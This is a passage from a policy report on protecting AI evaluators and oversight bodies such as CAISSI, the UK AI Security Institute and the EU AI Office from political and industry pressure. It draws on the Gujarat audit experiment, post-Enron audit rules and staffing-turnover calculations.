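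Pinal County, also in Arizona, lost four election directors in about two and a half years. The last, Geraldine Roll, resigned in June 2023, citing "ridicule, disrespect, intimidation, and attacks". The supervisors then voted unanimously to put elections under the county recorder, Dana Lewis, whom they cannot dismiss because voters elect the recorder. Issue One reports that the 2024 elections ran smoothly.

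This is encouraging, but intimidation was only part of Pinal's problem. One director had left days after a programming error spoiled some ballots. Another retired after the county certified results that she knew contained discrepancies. A competent recorder might have improved matters regardless of her legal position, and there is no record of anyone trying to push Lewis out, so the change rates as adopted. Cochise's supervisors also transferred election duties to their elected recorder in early 2023, but he had supported the full hand count, and the state's attorney general sued to stop the transfer. Electing an official protects them from the board, but this helps the public only if the official wants to run fair elections.

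The supervisors of Shasta County, California, did not have to dismiss anyone to appoint Clint Curtis, the election-system critic whose count was very slow in November 2026, because both of his predecessors had resigned. They chose him over Joanna Francescut, the assistant clerk, who later beat him in an election.

A superior can thus use a vacancy to regain much of the power that removal protection takes away. An AI oversight body needs a rule that a named deputy takes over when the head leaves and serves until an open competition produces a successor, with a deadline for choosing one. CAISSI's director does not require Senate confirmation, so the federal time limit on acting officials does not apply, and Raman or anyone else can act as director indefinitely.

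### Protecting publication

Executive instructions to publish are weak because the executive can withdraw or reinterpret them. The words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan left the decision to the officials who later stopped the reports. A law could instead require a testing body to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period, such as 60 days after finishing it. If the body had to leave something out for security reasons, it would have to say so and give the full text to a legislative committee. Obernolte's bill is an obvious place for this requirement.

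Fixed publication dates have held in a similar case. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her of rigging the figures but produced no evidence. The bureau published the next month's figures, which were also weak, on the scheduled day. The schedule did not protect McEntarfer's job, but it would have made a missing report obvious. The bureau missed its schedule only that autumn, when a government shutdown stopped its work.

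Many agencies also have scientific integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or alter research for political reasons. Wang (2026) revealed in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department removed the ban on political interference from its policy in 2026, after the Census Bureau issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with Trump. The policy is department-wide, so it should apply to CAISSI, but the department does not appear to have said publicly how it applies to AI testing. Such a ban offers little protection from superiors who can delete it, and Congress would have to put it in a statute to make it more durable.

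Secrecy makes it harder to protect posts, budgets and publication. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* argues that people cannot easily contest decisions that an intelligence agency makes behind closed doors. The public may not even learn that a classified test took place. A testing body can partly solve this by keeping a public register with the date of each evaluation and a broad description of its subject. People would then ask questions if a report did not appear long after the test was listed.

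Joint evaluations also help protect publication. Britain's institute had its own copy of the Kimi K3 results, so an American official could not have suppressed them alone. This protection lasts only while both partners can test the same models, and the White House's request to American companies in September showed how quickly that access can end.

### Protecting the budget

A superior who cannot dismiss an evaluator may still be able to deny her the computers she needs. Multi-year funding slows this down. If Congress gave CAISSI $30 million for three years instead of $10 million each year, the centre could sign longer contracts, and an unwelcome report in March would not put the money due in October at risk. But the executive can withhold money that Congress has approved. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the Trump administration hold back about $4 billion of foreign aid while a lawsuit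 continued.

A permanent source of money gives an agency stronger formal protection, but the agency's own leaders can decline the money and Congress can reduce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in *Seila Law*, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement against a legal challenge in 2024. In February 2025, however, the bureau's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next quarter's money, and that July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

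Fees from AI companies could also fund a regulator. This would free it from annual budget fights but might make it depend on the companies it checks. The law could reduce that risk by fixing the fee and making every large developer pay it, whatever the regulator finds.

A larger budget also makes an oversight body better able to withstand cuts. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, a $10 million budget pays for 40 evaluators and no computing. Cutting that budget by 20 percent, or $2 million, would remove eight of them. The same $2 million would be only 2 percent of a $100 million budget.

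### Do whistleblower channels still work?

American law protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a serious danger to public health or safety. Since 2012, it has also protected those who report censorship of research or technical information, if the censorship would cause or hide one of these problems. The law would probably protect an evaluator who reported that a superior had suppressed a finding that a model could help make a biological weapon, but probably not one who objected to losing a chart from a report. If the finding is classified, the evaluator may disclose it only to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general, and giving it to a newspaper could be a crime.

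An employee who suffers retaliation can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Both have been unreliable since early 2025. That February, Trump dismissed the head of the office, Hampton Dellinger, although Dellinger had legal protection against removal. While Dellinger fought the dismissal in court, he persuaded the board to temporarily reinstate more than 5,000 Agriculture Department employees. An appeals court then let his removal take effect, and the office soon dropped its inquiries into the mass dismissals. Trump had also dismissed a member of the board, which had too few members to issue final decisions from spring until October.

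The rule also makes agencies responsible for protecting their own employees in the new job category from retaliation, a role the Office of Special Counsel would otherwise have. An evaluator could therefore have to take a complaint about her department to the department itself.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, are an alternative, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge declined to reinstate them, despite finding the dismissals unlawful. In June 2026, Government Executive reported that political appointees were entering inspectors general's offices.

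Congress is probably the best remaining channel for CAISSI staff. Budd's and Khanna's letters show that members of both parties want to know what happened. A letter from one member does not compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. After the midterms, Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027. Before going to Congress, an evaluator should consult a federal employment lawyer. She should also ask for disputed instructions in writing and keep dated notes. She should not take official files home, because that could give her superior a valid reason to dismiss her.

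These channels rate as held, on the evidence of the temporary reinstatements, but that success came before a president replaced the person running them.

### The legal position in London and Brussels

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal independence than CAISSI. No statute created it, and ministers can change its work or close it. In February 2025 they renamed it and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff are better protected than the institute, because British ministers do not normally hire or dismiss civil servants, and a 2010 law requires selection on merit. An evaluator can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, normally after a qualifying period of service. She can also complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if someone asks her to act against the civil service's code.

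The EU's AI Office is harder to abolish. The Commission set it up by its own decision, within one of its departments, but the AI Act gives the Commission the job of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Only the European Parliament and the member states together can take that job away, and only on a Commission proposal. EU officials must not take instructions from any government. An official who considers an order irregular can ask her superior to put it in writing, a simple protection that other bodies could copy. But many of the Office's specialists have temporary contracts, which a superior can let expire without explaining why.

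The Office also answers to a political body, the European Commission. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but it has no equivalent requirement for the Office. Commissioners could, for example, delay an investigation to avoid a trade dispute. One safeguard is a panel of independent scientific experts, which can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Office does not have to open a case in response, but it cannot deny that it was warned.

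| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law require its work? | No, though a bill would give it a legal basis | No | Yes, the AI Act |
| Can political superiors redirect it? | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the Commission must still enforce the Act |
| Where can permanent staff challenge dismissal? | The merit board, unless they are in the new category | An employment tribunal | The EU courts |
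| Can it compel a company to cooperate? | No | No | Yes |

Britain's institute shows that a body can be useful without formal independence, as long as ministers want it to succeed. Their support is hard to rely on because a new government, or one critical report about a favoured company, could end it.

### Does legal independence produce independence in practice?

Researchers have compared legal independence with actual behaviour, mostly at central banks and economic regulators. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made little difference, but countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation. Where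 practice departs from the law, how often an agency's head is replaced may be a better measure of its independence.

Cukierman and colleagues treated replacing a central bank governor more often than every four or five years as a warning sign, because governors then hold office for less time than most governments. CAISSI lost two directors in four months. That is a bad sign, although one failed appointment at a young agency is weaker evidence than decades of central bank records.

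The evidence on other regulators is mixed. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links with regulators in other countries also mattered. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2013) used a larger sample and found that agencies with more legal independence tended to be more independent in practice. Removal protection and similar rules therefore have some empirical support. But governments may grant legal independence mainly to agencies they already intend to leave alone, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

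Protection from dismissal can also make appointments more political. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 senior appointees at West European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency had more formal independence. A minister who cannot remove an official later has more reason to choose a loyal one.

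The rules for an AI oversight body should therefore guard against political interference in appointments as carefully as in dismissals. An outside panel could draw up the shortlist and the law could set minimum qualifications, while ministers could still choose among the qualified candidates. A fixed term should run past the next election, so that a new government cannot fill the post as soon as it takes office.

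### The democratic objection

Voters can't remove an evaluator the way they can remove a president or a minister. If she can block a product or embarrass a government and keep her job whatever happens, she has power without accountability. This is the main argument for presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and people can make it in good faith. An administration that won an election promising to speed up AI can fairly object if unelected staff slow it down because they voted for someone else.

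Evaluators report facts, but they also choose what to test, and those choices are partly political. Khanna wants CAISSI to check Chinese models for propaganda, while British ministers told their institute to stop focusing on bias. Neither decision follows from technical expertise alone, and elected politicians have a good claim to make both.

Politicians have a much weaker claim to decide what evaluators find than to decide what they study. A minister can legitimately tell evaluators to study cyberattacks before bias, or allow the release of a model that did badly in a test. But if she changes the score, voters lose the information they need to judge her decision. Protecting findings makes politicians more accountable, since they can no longer present a political choice as a clean test result. Congress, which would pass any law protecting evaluators, also has its own democratic mandate.

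Even with these protections, a superior needs to be able to dismiss an evaluator who makes repeated errors or hides a conflict of interest. An outside panel could hear both sides within a few weeks. The permitted reasons for dismissal should not include "disagreement with policy", because almost any unwelcome finding would fit that description.

Britain has a useful precedent for handling the remaining disagreements. When a department's top official considers a minister's spending plan improper or poor value, the official can ask the minister for a written direction. The official must follow the direction, and the department normally publishes it. An AI oversight body could work the same way. A minister who wanted to withhold a report would have to sign an order giving her reasons, and the body would publish the order or, if the reasons were secret, send it to a legislative committee.

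## Keeping evaluators and auditors independent of the companies they check

A company that wants a softer report may not have to ask for one, as a minister usually would, because the evaluator already knows that the company pays her employer, decides whether she sees the next model, and might hire her. Companies can also spend money on elections, which affects the lawmakers who write the rules and the officials those lawmakers appoint.

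Each kind of influence would leave different traces in an evaluator's work:

| Source of influence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Payment | Scores that cluster just on the safe side of a danger threshold, or a company that stops hiring evaluators after bad reports |
| Access to models | Narrower tests after a critical report, or unwelcome results that appear late or not at all |
| Future jobs | Findings about one company that are milder than colleagues' findings in the year before the evaluator joins it |
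| Election spending | Reports that look normal, while new laws require fewer of them or set easier thresholds |

All of these traces can have innocent explanations. For example, a developer may restrict a model until it really does score just below a danger threshold. To find out whether the explanation is innocent, someone has to repeat the measurement. Researchers did this at factories in India, in the best experiment so far on auditors and the companies that pay them.

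### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution board. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants were paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory, a price so low that some auditors were probably making up readings.

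The researchers worked with the pollution board and took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
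3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

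Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat readings, 59 percent did. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84 percent of readings as legal when the true figure was about 56 percent. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

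Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. But when the researchers looked only at the gap between each audit and its repeat reading, the difference within firms could have been due to chance.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties. Honest reports changed behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where the plant was more than ten times over a limit, but in fewer than 10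 percent of cases where the excess was under half the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, and only the package as a whole rates as tested. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomize that step. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

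### American financial auditors after 2002

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a national board that registers auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose top finance executive worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

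Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, though independent directors now choose the audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The best evidence on these rules concerns inspection. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect auditors on their soil, even when those auditors checked companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Inspection of auditors therefore rates as tested, although countries that let inspectors in may differ in other ways. Gujarat is still the only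 good test of random assignment and payment from a central fund.

Industry can influence inspectors too. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The leaks involved board employees who had joined KPMG or wanted to. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI body that rechecks other people's evaluations should keep its choice of cases secret from anyone looking for a job.

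### How AI evaluators get paid

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It depends mostly on donations. OpenAI has said it offers outside assessors money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Even so, an evaluator may still worry that an unfavorable result will hurt its chances of getting the next contract.

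Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture's subsidiary Faculty leads the work. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI and has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to large companies. American rules would probably bar a financial auditor from having such a business relationship with a client. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

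Evaluators funded by donations can still have a conflict of interest if their donors own shares in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard for evaluators, because it lets donors keep such shares undisclosed. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gives his company shares to his sister, takes money from an investor's charity and gets a job offer in the middle of a test. This exaggerated example doesn't show that any real evaluator has slanted a result. But disclosing donors' shares and current job offers would take little effort, so the standard should require both.

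### Access to the models

In 2025, evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model, including METR and Apollo Research, had received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company much of the choice about what to include.

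Companies have since begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this mainly because a test of the finished model would miss dangers that can arise while a company is still using the model internally, as well as those that depend on how well the company monitors it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that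 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

A company that gives evaluators access to its models can also withdraw it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government tester in September 2026, the same month the White House asked companies to hold back new models. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

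Working inside the company may also make evaluators less impartial, because after months alongside a model's developers they may come to share the developers' view of what counts as a serious problem. Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became much more honest when their incentives changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Embedded evaluators should rotate between companies, and a colleague outside the company should review their conclusions.

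### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that in private talks, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The talks also covered having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

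METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the compromise in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR states its main conclusions freely but says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. As a result, readers cannot check most of METR's reasons for its conclusions.

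The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks from its models in July to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's right to publish its conclusions therefore rates as held, based on one fairly mild disagreement. Nobody knows yet what would happen if an evaluator found that a company should withdraw a profitable model.

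Companies have also had a say in what evaluators publish about them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts the report could include. An evaluator's contract should list the kinds of secret a company may remove, such as details of training methods, and let an outside expert settle disputes. Otherwise, a company could call almost any embarrassing fact commercially sensitive.

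| | Gujarat's new system | US financial audits | Embedded AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Researchers, by lot | The company's independent directors | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The company | The company, donors or the evaluator's owner |
| Who rechecks the work? | Independent colleges | A national board, for a sample of audits | Usually nobody |
| What does a false report cost the checker? | Pay, and possibly certification | A fine or a ban | Mainly reputation |

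### What the law requires

American states require companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators but do not require them to use any. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

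New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows a similar approach. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million.

The European Union goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary but which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a great deal. The code also forbids retaliation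 against outside researchers who test models in good faith and follow its conditions, and it generally lets a company delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

Anthropic notes that companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This is only a promise, and the companies still choose the evaluators.

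### Proposals for audits and a standards body

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. It warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. It also considers limiting how much auditors depend financially on the companies they audit, a limit that would be easier to meet if auditors had clients outside frontier AI or sold other services. Outside clients would help, but selling other services can create the conflict of interest that Andersen had at Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant. Apollo Research, for example, sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and would have a similar conflict if it evaluated a company that had bought Watcher.

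Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the result. This would make it harder for a company to steer them towards harmless questions, provided that someone else checks whether the company has made the important claims.

Nolan (2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian agency. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists it as a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, with "independent evaluation" in its full title. A civilian agency could require companies to accept evaluators they did not choose, which a voluntary scheme cannot do.

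The largest companies have also discussed creating their own standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks before Amodei publicly called in September for coordination on testing. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

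Industry can fund such a body without controlling it. Public companies and brokers pay for the American audit board through compulsory fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget. An AI body would need the same separation of funding from control. If the three companies could appoint its board or stop paying, they could influence every evaluator it certified. They could also write standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

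### Election spending and Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in 2026, the political group Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Leading the Future's funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

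Other AI money supported Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million on his campaign, and Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat* (Strauss, 2026) reports, based on media projections, that Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

The result does not show that Leading the Future's spending caused Bores' loss, because the groups supporting him spent more and Lasher had once worked for the congressman whose seat was open. The spending may have more effect on politicians who were not in the race. Brown and colleagues report Bores' warning that it would discourage other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI. A state senator who saw $7.6 million go into one primary might well hesitate to sponsor an audit bill, though nobody has measured this effect.

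Spending in support of a candidate also creates a problem. If Bores had won, he would have owed part of his victory to groups funded by a company that his laws would regulate. Neither supportive nor hostile spending would show up in an evaluator's test results. To detect it, someone would have to compare the AI money spent for or against each lawmaker with that lawmaker's later votes on evaluators' powers and budgets. An oversight body cannot prevent such spending, but its staff can avoid making political donations. A law that guarantees the body access to models is also harder to undo than an informal agreement.

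### Redesigning a contract on the Gujarat model

Suppose a laboratory hires an evaluator to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The laboratory negotiates the fee, reviews the draft and decides afterwards whether to hire the same team again. A contract on the Gujarat model would change each of these terms:

| Term | Old contract | New contract |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The laboratory chooses | An outside fund draws one by lot from a qualified list, after removing those with conflicts |
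| Fee | Negotiated | A flat $1 million, for work that costs about $900,000 |
| Repeat tests | None | A second team repeats some tests in half of all evaluations, chosen by lot after the first team has filed its report |
| Accuracy bonus | None | Up to 10 percent of the fee |
| Access | The laboratory can end it | Guaranteed for two years, with any refusal noted in the report |
| Publication | The laboratory reviews the draft | Main conclusions appear within 30 days, and an outside expert rules on disputed removals |

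If four laboratories need a total of 12 evaluations a year, these would cost $12 million. Six repeat checks at $400,000 each would add $2.4 million. Each laboratory would pay the fund $3.6 million a year, whatever the evaluators found. That is less than 2 percent of the $200 million or more that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity each year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

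The contract requires repeating half of the evaluations because Gujarat's rate of 20 percent would be too low when each evaluator does so few. At that rate, an evaluator with three assignments a year would have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of not being checked that year. Repeating half lowers that chance to about 13 percent.

Comparing two test results is harder than comparing two pollution readings. If a model succeeds on about half of the tasks and each team gives it a different set of 100, the scores will often differ by several percentage points even when both teams are honest, and about one time in 20 they will differ by more than 14. The bonus formula has to allow for that. The second team must also test a saved copy of the same model version with the same computing budget. If the second team gets a much higher score, the first team probably missed something. A lower score may only mean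 that the second team was less skilled at getting the model to perform well, so it should not cost the first team its bonus.

### What breaks when there are few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Suppose, by contrast, that only five groups can run the hardest AI tests. If one sells the laboratory a monitoring tool, another gets most of its money from an investor in the laboratory, and a third has staff inside a rival, only two are left without these conflicts of interest.

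Drawing lots between two groups does little to stop a laboratory from predicting its evaluator. Each group would also know that the other would recheck its work and that their roles would soon be reversed, so they might go easy on each other. The threat to remove a careless group from the list would lose its force too, because removing one would leave nobody to check the other. Random assignment could also make the tests worse if it sent biologists to assess hacking skills.

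A fund could manage some of this by assigning specialists separately for each type of test and asking a government institute to do the repeat checks. It could assign evaluators for two years instead of one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to put a lot of work into learning about a client, as embedded evaluators do. A rule against working inside two companies at once would make the shortage worse, so laboratories should accept individual confidentiality agreements instead of excluding a whole organization.

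The laboratory must also agree to the contract. A regulator ordered Gujarat's plants to accept their auditors, but an AI laboratory could leave a voluntary scheme after its first bad report. The nearest legal equivalent to that order is the European Commission's power to appoint independent experts. The Commission could draw them by lot from a standing list and pay them itself.

### Moving between companies and oversight

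Many of the people best able to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and many will want to go back. A long ban on returning would protect independence but leave oversight bodies with fewer people who understand the technology.

Evidence suggests that the prospect of a future job can influence decisions, though not always in the company's favour. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the prospect of private work generally went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show off their skills, although there were signs of leniency among some of them. An AI company might likewise hire an evaluator because she is good at finding flaws, or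 because she has been easy to deal with.

Rules that target conflicts of interest make more sense than a ban on everyone with industry experience. American federal employees must already step aside from matters affecting a company where they are seeking work. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and their institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Private evaluators have fewer ways to restrict such moves. California, where many of them work, generally does not let an employer stop former staff from joining another company.

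The American audit rule avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead of the employee, but copying it could backfire in AI. If a group could not test a company that had recently hired one of its staff, a company could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one member of its team. With only two qualified groups, that would leave only one able to test the company. A better rule would let the group continue but require it to replace anyone who had worked closely with the departing employee. It would also require a repeat check of that employee's last evaluations.

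A two-year ban on testing a former employer's models is probably long enough for evaluators who come from industry, since knowledge of particular models goes out of date quickly. They could work on other companies' models in the meantime, as Burns could have done at CAISSI. They should also sell their shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. Until an evaluator can sell her shares in a company, she should not test that company or its direct competitors, because a bad result for a competitor could also increase the value of her shares.

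An oversight body could pay departing staff their salary for six months if they agree not to work during that time for any company whose models they tested in their last year. For three evaluators a year on $150,000 salaries, this would cost $225,000 annually. The body should agree on these terms with staff before hiring them. It should also require staff to report job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and move them to another company's model that day. Staff will report talks only if doing so doesn't harm their careers, so managers should treat such reports as routine and keep them out of performance reviews.

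## Staffing and handover so that the work survives departures

Even a well-protected oversight body will lose evaluators to retirement, moves abroad and better-paid jobs, and intimidation may still drive out a few. It needs to know how many departures it can absorb and what it can do beforehand to limit the damage.

### How many trained people does a team of 40 have?

Suppose a body has 40 evaluator posts, takes six months to fill a vacancy and needs a year to train each newcomer. Both times are assumptions, though six months is plausible for hiring. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and some posts also require security vetting.

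At 12.3 percent yearly departures, the rate calculated earlier for chief local election officials in 2024, the steps are:

1. Call the number of filled posts *N*. Each year 0.123*N* people leave, and each post then stays empty for half a year, so on average 0.0615*N* posts are vacant.
2. Filled and vacant posts add up to 40, so *N* = 40 / 1.0615, or 37.7.
3. To keep its numbers steady, the body hires as many people as it loses, about 4.6 a year. Each trains for a year, so about 4.6 people are in training at any time.
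4. That leaves about 33 fully trained evaluators.

With *r* for the yearly departure rate, and *h* and *t* for the hiring and training times in years, the formula is:

trained staff = 40 × (1 − *rt*) / (1 + *rh*)

| Yearly departures | Vacant posts | In training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 percent (election chiefs, 2004) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 35 |
| 12.3 percent (election chiefs, 2024) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 33 |
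| 30 percent (an invented crisis) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 24 |

The last row flatters the body, because 24 experienced people would also have to teach ten newcomers.

The same formula shows which improvement helps most:

| Change | Trained staff at 12.3 percent | Trained staff at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 24.3 |
| Hiring takes three months instead of six | 34.0 | 26.0 |
| Training takes six months instead of a year | 35.4 | 29.6 |
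| Half as many people leave | 36.4 | 31.6 |

Reducing departures helps most, because each one avoided prevents a vacancy and saves a year of training. Halving training time helps more than halving hiring time, mainly because training takes longer. At the 12.3 percent rate, cutting three months from either hiring or training adds about one trained evaluator, so the body should start with whichever costs less.

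A body that expects to lose four or five people a year can also hire replacements before they resign. If it always had a replacement ready, it would have 35 trained evaluators instead of 33, but its ministry would have to let it exceed 40 posts for short periods.

The formula assumes that people leave at a steady pace, so a low average rate does not protect the body against many people leaving at once. If eight trained evaluators resigned in one week, the body would drop from 33 to 25, and their replacements would not be ready for 18 months.

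### Two people for every critical task

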